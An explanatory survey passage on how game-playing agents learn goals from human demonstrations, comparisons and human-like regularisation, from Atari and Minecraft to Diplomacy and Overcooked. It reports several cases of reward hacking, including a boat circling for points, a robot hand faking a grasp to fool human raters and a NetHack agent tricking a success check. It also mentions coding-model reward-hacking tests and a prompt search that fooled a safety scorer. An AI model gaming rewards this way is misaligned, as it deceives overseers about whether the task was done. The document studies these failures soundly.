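If the classifier gives an action a 10% probability of being human, the reward is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 90% it is 2.30. As the agent becomes more human-like, the classifier has to detect subtler differences. In the ideal case, it ends up giving every action a 50% probability.

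Unlike behaviour cloning, this method also evaluates situations that the agent reaches itself. If a racing agent drifts towards the edge of the track, the classifier can detect that human drivers are rarely there, so reinforcement learning favours actions that bring the car back.

But a classifier that always returns 50% gives a reward of 0.69 for everything. This is a constant reward, which explains any behaviour. The agent may have learned to play well, but the final classifier can't tell another agent what to aim for. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to solve this problem by building the reward into the classifier:

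D = exp(f) ÷ (exp(f) + π)

Here f is the learned reward for an action in a given situation, and π is the probability the agent's policy gives that action. Suppose the human takes an action 80% of the time, the agent takes it 20% of the time, and the situation is equally common in the human's play and the agent's. A perfect classifier then gives D = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%, so exp(f) is 0.8. When the agent also takes the action 80% of the time, D falls to 50%, but f stays the same and can serve as a reward after training.

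### Why Atari was difficult

*Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) tried this approach on games because it had worked well for simulated robots. At the time, reinforcement learning with the real score beat humans on about 70% of Atari games, but no inverse reinforcement learning method had reached human level on any of them.

For each game, Tucker and colleagues used eight recordings of an expert program that had trained on the real score. In *Catcher*, a simple game in which the player catches falling blocks with a paddle, their best agents played about as well as the expert. In the Atari racing game *Enduro*, the expert scored over 400 points, while an agent trained with the standard method, adapted for pictures, scored 0. Their improved agents scored some points, but far fewer than the expert. They had learned to accelerate and stay on the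 road, but not to avoid other cars.

One reason was the size of the input. After the usual processing, an Atari agent receives four small greyscale pictures, or 28,224 numbers. One of the hardest simulated robots in such experiments is described by only 376. With so many details and only eight recordings, the classifier could memorise the expert's games instead of learning what made them good. Tucker and colleagues checked this with new recordings by the same expert, and a classifier trained on too little play often mistook them for the agent's.

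Rewards in games also change abruptly. A shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing, whereas a robot gets a little more reward for each centimetre it moves towards its goal. As in behaviour cloning, if experts swerve both left and right round an obstacle, the agent can crash into it. Here, this happens because the reward model gives both directions about the same reward.

The reward also changes as the agent learns, so each update to the classifier makes some of the agent's earlier experience out of date. Tucker and colleagues therefore kept the average and spread of the rewards fixed, and trained the classifier on play from the current and several earlier versions of the agent. They also trained a separate network to compress each picture into a short list of numbers for the classifier. Using more of the agent's play helped most.

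*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) cites these Atari results as failures that occurred despite near-perfect demonstrations and extensive tuning. Its method learns a reward from recordings ranked from worse to better, a form of learning from comparisons, and can produce an agent that outplays the person who made the recordings. The ranking indicates which play to move away from, information that unranked recordings lack.

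Aytar and others used a much simpler reward, which the agent received when it reached checkpoints from YouTube videos of expert play. According to Tucker and colleagues, the agent beat average human scores on three Atari games that are hard to explore. This approach works well when progress means reaching a series of places, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it doesn't reveal why the player went there.

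### Adversarial imitation in a learned world

*Imitation learning through imagination in latent space* (Amozova, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2026) combined adversarial imitation with a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen after each action. The network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, then predicts how those numbers will change. The agent can practise inside these predictions, much as Murphy's program tried out possible futures in the emulator, although the predictions may be wrong.

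Amozova and colleagues created Dreamer-GAIL from Dreamer, an existing agent of this kind that normally learns from the game's score, by replacing the score with a classifier. The world model generates imagined sequences of play, and the classifier compares them with human recordings compressed by the same network. The classifier then has far fewer numbers to compare than if it worked directly on the pictures.

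They tested it on two Atari games and on *Crafter*, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, using ten stretches of human play per game, each 1,024 steps long. In *Seaquest*, where the player controls a submarine, the agent learned to shoot enemies, rescue divers and come up for air. In *Alien*, it learned to avoid the aliens long enough to destroy most of the eggs in a level. In *Crafter*, it mostly just stayed alive, though in one training run it also gathered wood, built a table and made a pickaxe.

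Dreamer-GAIL beat all the other imitation methods in all three games, and finished behind only two agents that had learned from the real score. It almost matched them in *Alien*, but was about 700 points behind the weaker of them in *Seaquest*. These results are much better than the *Enduro* result from 2018, and the demonstrations came from people instead of a program.

However, Dreamer-GAIL practiced for 100 million steps in each Atari game, while two of the other adversarial methods practiced for 2.5 million. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the world model and how much from the extra practice. The two score-trained agents, which took 50 million steps, also used older methods than Dreamer. Comparing Dreamer-GAIL with Dreamer trained on the real score would have shown more clearly how much performance the agent lost by learning from the classifier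 instead.

The poor result in *Crafter* may be partly due to the recordings. Amozova and colleagues suggest that the game needs a wider variety of human play, perhaps including unsuccessful attempts. Players do many different things in *Crafter*, and ten stretches of play may show each activity only a few times. The agent also trained for only 20 million steps in this game, and its learning curves suggested that it could still improve.

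### What people leave intact

All the methods so far need a recording of someone playing. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to infer people's preferences from a single state of the environment they have been acting in, much as the robot in the first section inferred them from a pristine carpet.

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain the idea with a vase. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and her vase stands on the shortest route. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching the door, it will knock the vase over. But when the robot arrives, it can see that the vase is intact. If Alice had wanted it broken, she would have broken it already, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have knocked it over at some point while crossing the room. The best explanation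 is that she has been walking round it.

To turn this into a calculation, the program imagines what Alice might have done before the robot arrived:

P(state | r) = the sum of P(past | r) over all pasts that end in that state

Here r is a possible reward for Alice, and a past is a sequence of actions she might have taken. The program calculates the probability of each past using much the same model as before, of a noisy but sensible person. It then looks for the reward that makes the observed state most probable.

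For example, suppose Alice loses 1 point for the extra step it takes to walk round the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she walks round it 27% of the time. If she would lose 5 points for breaking it, she walks round it 98% of the time. After one crossing, an intact vase is only weak evidence that she cares. After five crossings, the chance that it is still intact is 0.14% if she doesn't care and 91% if she does, so an intact vase is strong evidence that she cares.

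The calculation gives no weight to things that happen without effort. A vase gets dusty whether or not Alice likes dust, so a dusty vase is little evidence of what she wants. But someone has to put apples in a basket, so if the robot sees a basket of apples near a tree, it can infer that Alice has been picking them and might like some help. In Minecraft, a fenced field of wheat would be similar evidence, because someone must have built the fence and planted the wheat.

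An intact object is informative only if people had a real chance of breaking it. If the vase stands in a corner that Alice never passes, it will survive whether she cares about it or not. Shah and Krasheninnikov test this case, and their method learns little about the vase. The result also depends on how long the program assumes Alice has been there, because if she moved in this morning, even a vase in the middle of the room may have survived by luck.

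Some states also show what people have put up with. If Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward won't favour tidiness, although she may want a robot to tidy it. Shah and Krasheninnikov add the inferred reward to the one the robot was given, with a weight that sets the balance between them. They say it would be better to ask Alice when the two conflict.

The experiments used only small grid worlds, where the program could list every state and knew exactly what each action would do. It needed that knowledge to work out what Alice must have done. A single snapshot of a game doesn't reveal its rules, so in a larger game the agent would first have to learn them by playing, and it might break vases while learning.

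## If the score misleads, can people's comparisons of play replace it?

Inferring an aim from recorded moves is difficult, so designers often use the points a game already awards. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes researchers doing this with *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for getting round it.

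The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never finished the race. Its average score was about 20% higher than human players' average.

### Why circling was the best policy

As an invented example, suppose a trip round the course takes two minutes and passes 50 targets worth 1 point each, while the circle takes six seconds and hits three. In two minutes, the agent can drive 20 circles and score 60 points instead of 50. Finishing the race adds no points, so circling is the better policy under this reward, and more training only makes the agent better at it.

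The points along the course are a shaped reward, like the one for making a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. DeepMind (2020) points out that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that every position has a value and the agent receives the change in value when it moves. If the value is the distance along the course, the boat gains 10 points for driving 10 metres forward and loses 10 for driving back. Without discounting, driving in a full circle earns nothing.

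*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. One comes from experiments, first published in 2019, with small battles in StarCraft II. The agents earned a reward for damaging enemy units, but units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that grow back. The agents let the shields recover and then shot them down again instead of destroying the units.

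Another example is VPT, the Minecraft agent that learned from videos. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory even though the player hasn't made it. The item is useless, but the reward program counted it. The agent that began reinforcement learning from the general cloned policy learned to earn reward this way, while the one that began from the early-game policy did not. This may be another reason the early-game policy was the better starting point.

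### Asking people which clip is better

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. The following year, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how an agent could learn Atari games from such feedback. People can't judge every moment of the thousands of hours that an agent may need to practise. A reward model therefore learns to predict their judgements and supplies the reward in their place. Three processes run side by side:

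1. The agent plays, and trains by reinforcement learning on the rewards that the model predicts.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from this play, each one to two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model gives a number to every step. If R_A and R_B are the totals for clips A and B, then

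P(person prefers A) = exp(R_A) ÷ (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

This is the earlier formula for human choices, with two options and β set to 1. The result depends only on the difference between the totals. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

The model trains with the same cross-entropy loss as behaviour cloning, with the clip the person chose as the target. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 88% to 84% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, so one careless answer has less effect on the model.

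Comparisons also solve a problem from inverse reinforcement learning, where a constant reward can explain any recording. A constant reward predicts that people will choose either clip in a pair with 50% probability, so it fits badly if they consistently prefer some clips to others.

### Five hours of human judgement

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on seven Atari games. For each game, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then made 5,500 comparisons in roughly five hours. They judged less than 1% of the agent's play. The computing for one game cost about $25, and the labour would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

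The researchers also had a program answer instead of a person, always preferring the clip with the higher real score. With 3,300 of these answers, the agent matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning in *BeamRider* and *Pong*. In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, it improved a lot but never reached that level. Human answers usually worked about as well as the program's, or slightly worse.

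In two games, the results depended on what people could see in the clips they compared. In *Q\*bert*, the agent trained on people's comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In *Enduro*, the agent trained on comparisons did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the real score. An agent driving at random rarely overtakes other cars, so the score gives it little to learn from, but people tended to prefer clips in which the car was catching up with others.

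The same method can also teach goals that a game doesn't score. An agent in *Enduro* learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with the other cars instead of passing them. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, and nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip. In both cases, though, the researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching.

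### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons can't help much if the agent never does anything worth preferring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore began with recordings of an expert game tester, who played each of nine Atari games between three and nine times. The agent first learned from these recordings by Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, then trained on a reward model while new comparisons kept arriving. Some runs also added automatic comparisons, which always ranked a clip of the expert above a clip of the agent's early play.

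A full run used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours at the rate the researchers assumed. The expert needed only 12 to 84 minutes per game to make the recordings. In most runs, however, a program with access to the real score again made the comparisons.

Learning from both demonstrations and comparisons beat learning from demonstrations alone in seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone.

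The table gives average scores from the runs with the full set of comparisons and the automatic ones. The last column shows results for the same learning method trained on the real score.

| Game | Expert's recordings | Learned reward | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beamrider* | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| *Breakout* | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| *Enduro* | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| *Hero* | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
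| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| *Pong* | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| *Q\*bert* | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| *Seaquest* | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues count two of these results as superhuman, *Pong* and *Enduro*. They leave out *Breakout*, where a run's score depended heavily on whether the agent discovered how to send the ball behind the wall. The expert was not very good at *Pong* or *Enduro*, and in *Enduro* the recordings held the agent back. In most of the other games, the agent performed far worse than the expert.

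Part of the gap arises because a comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. Against a clip worth 10 points, a person would prefer a clip worth 11 just as they would one worth 100, and the recorded answer would be the same. In *Seaquest*, the reward model never learned how much more bringing divers to the surface was worth than shooting enemies.

When contractors gave the answers, the results were similar in most games but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*. Between 5% and 10% of their answers were mistakes, which did serious damage only in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The contractors' preferences also differed from the score. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they marked down clips in which the character died, although the score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring,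 so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. Like the agent in *CoastRunners*, it was exploiting a flawed reward, though this one came from people.

### What happens when the feedback stops

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and its rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

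Ibarz and colleagues took the finished reward model from their best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished model might be expected to make learning easier. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

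The reward model was trained on clips of earlier agents, so its predictions were reliable only for similar play. A new agent reaches situations that nobody has judged, and the model's predicted reward will be too high for some of them. An agent that copies demonstrations drifts into unfamiliar situations by accident, but reinforcement learning steers an agent toward those with the highest predicted reward, including those where the prediction is wrong.

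If the annotator keeps comparing clips, some will soon show the exploit. The annotator prefers the other clips, so the predicted reward for the exploit falls. Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop temporarily when feedback continued, but they saw persistent reward hacking only with a frozen reward model.

This is good evidence for keeping an annotator involved, but a person can be deceived by appearances, unlike a program with access to the real score. Dharna and colleagues recount a case from the work on human preferences in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it. More feedback of the same kind would have rewarded this behavior further. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

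### Learning from a ranking to outplay the recordings

T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, needs only a set of ranked recordings, with no further feedback once training begins. It cuts clips from the recordings, treats the clip from the higher-ranked recording as the better one, and fits a reward model with the same formula as before. An agent then learns to maximize that reward through ordinary reinforcement learning.

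Suppose people rank three recordings of a racing game, and the driver passes 10 cars in the worst, 20 in the next and 40 in the best. A reward that rises with every car passed would fit this ranking, and it would be higher still for a driver who passed 200. An agent that pursues this reward can therefore do better than the best recording.

In the main Atari tests, T-REX learned from recordings of another agent at 12 stages of its training, ranked by real score. T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight games. It averaged 587 points in *Enduro*, where the best recording scored 84, and 221 in *Breakout*, where the best scored 32. In *Hero* it scored 0, although the best recording had scored 13,235. *Hero* was also one of the games in which Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward model failed.

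T-REX assumes that whatever separates good recordings from bad ones also separates excellent play from good play, which was not always true. In *Pong*, the reward model learned to reward long games with no clear winner. In *Q\*bert*, the agent scored 32,346, while the best recording scored 800, but it did this by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no recording showed. The learned reward tracked the real score poorly in that game, so the high score is weak evidence that T-REX learned the aim of the game.

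T-REX assumes that the ranking is mostly correct. When crowdworkers compared the recordings, they agreed with the real scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outplayed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With recordings of human novices, ranked by real score, it beat the best human recording in three of five games, but not in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Clone first, then learn preferences

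In a modern 3D game, an untrained agent mostly wanders near its starting point, so people have little to compare. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent in the same order that developers train chatbots. They first trained it to imitate a large amount of human behaviour, then refined it on chosen examples, and finally applied reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on preferences.

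They ran their test in *Bleeding Edge*, an online game for two teams of four. Players start on an island and take about ten seconds to leave it by one of three jump pads. They wanted an agent that always chose the same pad.

| Stage | Training material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 9,875 hours of human play | Reaches a pad in 56% of runs |
| Fine-tuning | 300 chosen runs, 100 for each pad | Reaches a pad in 89% of runs, with all three in use |
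| Reward model | About 100 comparisons of the agent's own runs | Predicts over 90% of preferences on new runs |
| Reinforcement learning | 9,600 runs, about a day of play | Consistently reaches the left pad |

The reward model needed so few comparisons partly because it reused the cloned agent's network, which already picked out the important features of the picture. A version with random features did worse at every number of comparisons tested.

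The same procedure worked badly for the right pad, which the agent reached in only about 40% of runs after a day of training. Half the runs began on the right-hand side of the island, and from there the fine-tuned agent almost never went to the right pad, so it had almost no successes to learn from. VPT had the same difficulty with smelting iron. Jelley and colleagues added a stage in which the agent copied the 20% of its own earlier runs that the reward model rated highest. Reinforcement learning then trained it to reach the right pad reliably too.

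The preferences in this experiment came from a fixed rule that put the chosen pad first and faster runs ahead of slower ones. The experiment therefore shows that the sequence can work, but not how well it would work with a game designer who is inconsistent or hard to please.

An earlier DeepMind project used human judgements on a much larger scale. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a virtual playhouse full of furniture and toys. A person makes up requests, such as putting a roll of tissue in the bathtub, and the agent tries to carry them out. The agents first learned by imitating recordings of two people playing together.

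Two such sessions are usually too different to compare, since the rooms, requests and conversations all vary. Raters instead watched one recording and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. The reward model estimates a value U for everything that has happened so far. If a rater marks progress between two moments, U should be higher at the later one, and if the rater marks a mistake, it should be lower. The formula for comparing clips then applies to the two moments. The agent's reward at each step is

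r = U(after the step) − U(before the step)

These rewards add up to the final U minus the initial U. As with rewards for distance along a racecourse, an agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping an object if U falls as much with each drop as it rises with each pick-up.

In live tests, people judged 89% of the trained agent's sessions successful, over nine-tenths of the rate for human players. The agent also did better than an agent that had more than twice as many parameters but was trained only to copy people. Another agent, trained on hand-written rewards for six kinds of task, did well on those tasks but poorly on requests that people made up. In this setting, human judgement was a better source of reward than a programmed score.

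DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports that the copying agent succeeded at building towers 28% of the time. One round of feedback and reinforcement learning raised this to 57%, and a second round raised it to 72%, compared with 61% for human players.

The project needed 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 five-minute sessions, roughly three and a half years of footage. Abramson and colleagues also warn that marks of immediate progress may produce short-sighted agents. If raters usually mark dropping an object as a mistake, an agent may avoid dropping objects even when the task requires it.

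### Replacing the human judge

A language model can judge play far more cheaply than people can. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for *NetHack*, a 1987 dungeon game, whose reward model learned from a language model's judgements of progress. In research published in 2024, the agent reached a character called the Oracle in 40% of its attempts, which earlier methods had often failed to do.

The researchers then watched the agent play. The Oracle lives several levels down, but the agent stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold. This made the character hallucinate, so nearby monsters kept changing their appearance. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. The flaw was in this hand-written check, not in the language model's judgement. The researchers suspect that earlier agents missed it because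 they didn't explore the game well enough.

A learned judge can also have flaws. In another project in the same collection, a search for prompts that would make a chatbot answer unsafely also found prompts that made the scoring model mistake safe answers for unsafe ones. The researchers replaced the scoring model with a judge that compared answers side by side, which was harder to fool.

A flawed reward doesn't always lead to reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes recent tests in which researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than they expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained don't readily transfer tricks between problems. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models transferred tricks much more readily in separate tests with supervised fine-tuning.

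## When is it better to play like a human than to play to win?

The methods described so far use human moves and judgements to show an agent what to aim for or to help it get started. When people are also playing, the agent's results depend on how they play too. A chess program can win with moves that no person would choose, but an agent that needs a partner's help may fail with a good plan if the partner expects a different one.

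### Opponents and partners

A game is zero-sum if one side's gains are always the other side's losses. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain that well-designed self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. If the game is balanced, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. There may be several equilibria, but they all guarantee the same result, so it doesn't matter which one the training finds.

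An opponent's mistakes help the agent, but a partner's mistakes hurt it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, the agent picks a branch where it expects 3 points against the best reply, and it gets 7 because the human replies badly. In the cooperative game, where both players receive the same score, the agent picks the branch that could earn 8 points, but the human chooses wrongly and they get 1, the worst possible outcome.

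An agent trained by self-play can fail with a human partner who makes no mistakes, because the two may follow different conventions. Suppose that two people meeting in a corridor pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. If two copies of an agent learn to keep left, they never collide, so self-play gives them no reason to change. But if 90% of people keep right, the agent will collide with all of those people. More self-play won't show the agent which convention people use, because both are equilibria.

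The clearest case is when an agent has to use language with people. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that an agent that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not use English. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the cooperative card game *Hanabi* together. These agents used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

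### Diplomacy without human games

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support any other unit's attack, including another player's, so players can rarely get far without allies, although only one can win. If the game ends in a draw, the players share the points according to how many centres they hold. The average score is therefore one seventh, or 14.3%. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

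*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program from Facebook's AI researchers that learned the no-press game without human data. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, far too many to check, so one network proposes promising combinations and another estimates how good the resulting positions are for each player. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, plays it, and trains both networks on the result. It also makes small changes to good combinations to find others that the first network missed.

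In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA scored 78% against top human players over 26 games, after an adjustment for luck. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA scored about 86% against it, even when DORA searched for extra moves during play. Self-play had therefore found only an approximate equilibrium, but it was good enough to beat people.

In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and plans one turn ahead.

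| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3–8% |
| Agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did worse than average among human-like players, but human-like players did even worse among copies of DORA. The third row is the best evidence that conventions were the problem, because its two programs differed only in the random numbers used in training. In Diplomacy, a support order works only if it exactly matches the attack. Two allies must therefore agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and programs trained separately can learn different ways of choosing.

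The agent in the last two rows started from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to propose orders during training. It easily beat SearchBot but did as badly as the others against DORA. Starting from human games seems to have led it to conventions that worked with human-like players but not with players who followed different conventions.

The number of players doesn't fully explain these results, because self-play from scratch also reached a superhuman level in six-player poker. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that self-play may have succeeded in poker because players have few opportunities to cooperate.

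### A penalty for departing from human play

An agent can look for good moves while staying close to the way people play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method for this called piKL. It begins with a policy τ that behaviour cloning has learned from human games. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

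U = expected value of π − λ × D

where D is the KL divergence introduced with VPT's penalty, this time with the new policy first:

D = the sum over all actions a of π(a) × ln(π(a) ÷ τ(a))

The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play. When the new policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, which measures that departure, the penalty is larger for adding a move that people never make than for dropping one they do make.

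If π is the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve U. This means that Q(a) − λ ln(π(a) ÷ τ(a)), where Q(a) is the value of action a, must be the same for every action the policy uses. Rearranging gives

π(a) = τ(a) × exp(Q(a) ÷ λ) ÷ Z

where Z, as before, makes the probabilities add up to 1. If people chose all moves equally often, this would be the earlier formula for noisy human choices, with β = 1 ÷ λ.

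For example, people might choose one move, worth 0, 90% of the time and another, worth 1, 10% of the time.

| λ | Common move, worth 0 | Rare move, worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

At λ = 1, the rare move has a weight of 0.1 × e, or 0.27, against 0.9 for the common one. A small λ makes the agent choose the better move almost every time, as long as people sometimes choose it. If only one person in a million would play it, the agent plays it about 2% of the time even at λ = 0.1. If nobody would ever play it, the agent never does either, however valuable the move is.

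In Diplomacy, the value of a move also depends on what the other players do. The program therefore uses the formula to predict every player's policy, recalculates the values from these predictions, and repeats this many times.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method in no-press Diplomacy against six copies of the cloned policy. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human orders better than the same kind of search without a penalty and scored about 5% higher, so a small penalty made the agent stronger among human-like players. The advantage was smaller in a mixed group of programs, where the method scored 32.9% and a similar search without the penalty scored 31.3%.

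In theory, a two-player zero-sum game offers no such benefit, because an equilibrium strategy is already safe against any opponent. Jacob and colleagues prove that the penalty still leads to an approximate equilibrium, but the possible error grows in proportion to λ.

### Diplodocus and Cicero

Diplodocus, the program in Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 paper on no-press Diplomacy, uses this penalty during self-play but is otherwise trained much like DORA. Its value network learns to estimate how good a position is when strong but human-like players continue from it.

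The program also allows for differences between people. When it predicts the other players' moves, it draws λ from a range of values, so that some simulated players stick closely to human habits and others depart from them more readily for higher value. It usually chooses its own moves with a very small λ, which favors strong replies to the humanlike play it predicts.

The researchers organised a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human and program, who played at least five games.

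| Program | How it trained | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker human penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best reply to cloned human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

Each average has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger, and because their training was so similar, it is good evidence that the human penalty helped. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

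Cicero plays the full game, in which players negotiate in private before every turn. Its developers at Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, had records of about 40,000 human games with 12.9 million messages. Cicero works as follows:

1. A cloned policy predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversation so far.
2. piKL adjusts these predictions according to how much each player would gain from different orders. If a player promises to do something against their own interests, Cicero can therefore predict that they will break the promise.
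3. Cicero chooses orders that do well against the predictions, with a small penalty (λ = 0.003) for orders that a human would be unlikely to give after the same conversation.
4. A language model writes messages that fit these orders and the orders Cicero would like the other player to give.
5. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy.

In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who were not told that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

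These results show that the combination works with people, but they don't show how much the human penalty contributed, because no version without the penalty took part. The league also allowed only five minutes for each round of negotiation, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped Cicero's occasional contradictions go unnoticed. Cicero modeled only how a message would affect the current turn's orders, not how it might build or damage trust over a whole game.

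### Learning to share a kitchen

In Diplomacy, players are rivals even when they cooperate. Carroll and colleagues studied a game of pure cooperation, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both receive the same reward for every soup.

For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded people playing together and trained a cloned policy on some of the recordings. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this clone as its partner. The agent learned what worked best with a partner who played roughly like a person, without having to copy people itself.

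In a study with 60 people, researchers compared an agent trained with a clone of human players to agents trained only with other agents. The agent trained with the clone scored higher in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In some kitchens, it also did better with a person than two people did together. The researchers suspect the benefit was smaller in some kitchens because the clone was a poor model of people there.

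The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. If a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents moved as if everyone would go in a particular direction for each part of the job, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the clone used both pots and often adapted to the person's route.

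Perhaps the clone helped only because it was less predictable than a self-play partner, and not because it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found that varied partners could indeed replace human data in this game. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start. Save every agent at the beginning of training, halfway to its final score, and at the end.
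2. Train a new agent with all 96 saved versions as partners. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Partners trained from different starts learn different conventions, and their earlier versions serve as less skilled partners. In a study with 114 people, teams of a person and the new agent served more soups than teams with any other agent tested, including one trained with a human clone. People also preferred the new agent as a partner. Leaving out the less skilled earlier versions cut the number of soups served with a simulated human from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

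This is a good reply to the claim that an agent needs human data to work with people. But each clone learned from half of just five human games per kitchen, so the study doesn't show that variety would beat a large collection of recordings.

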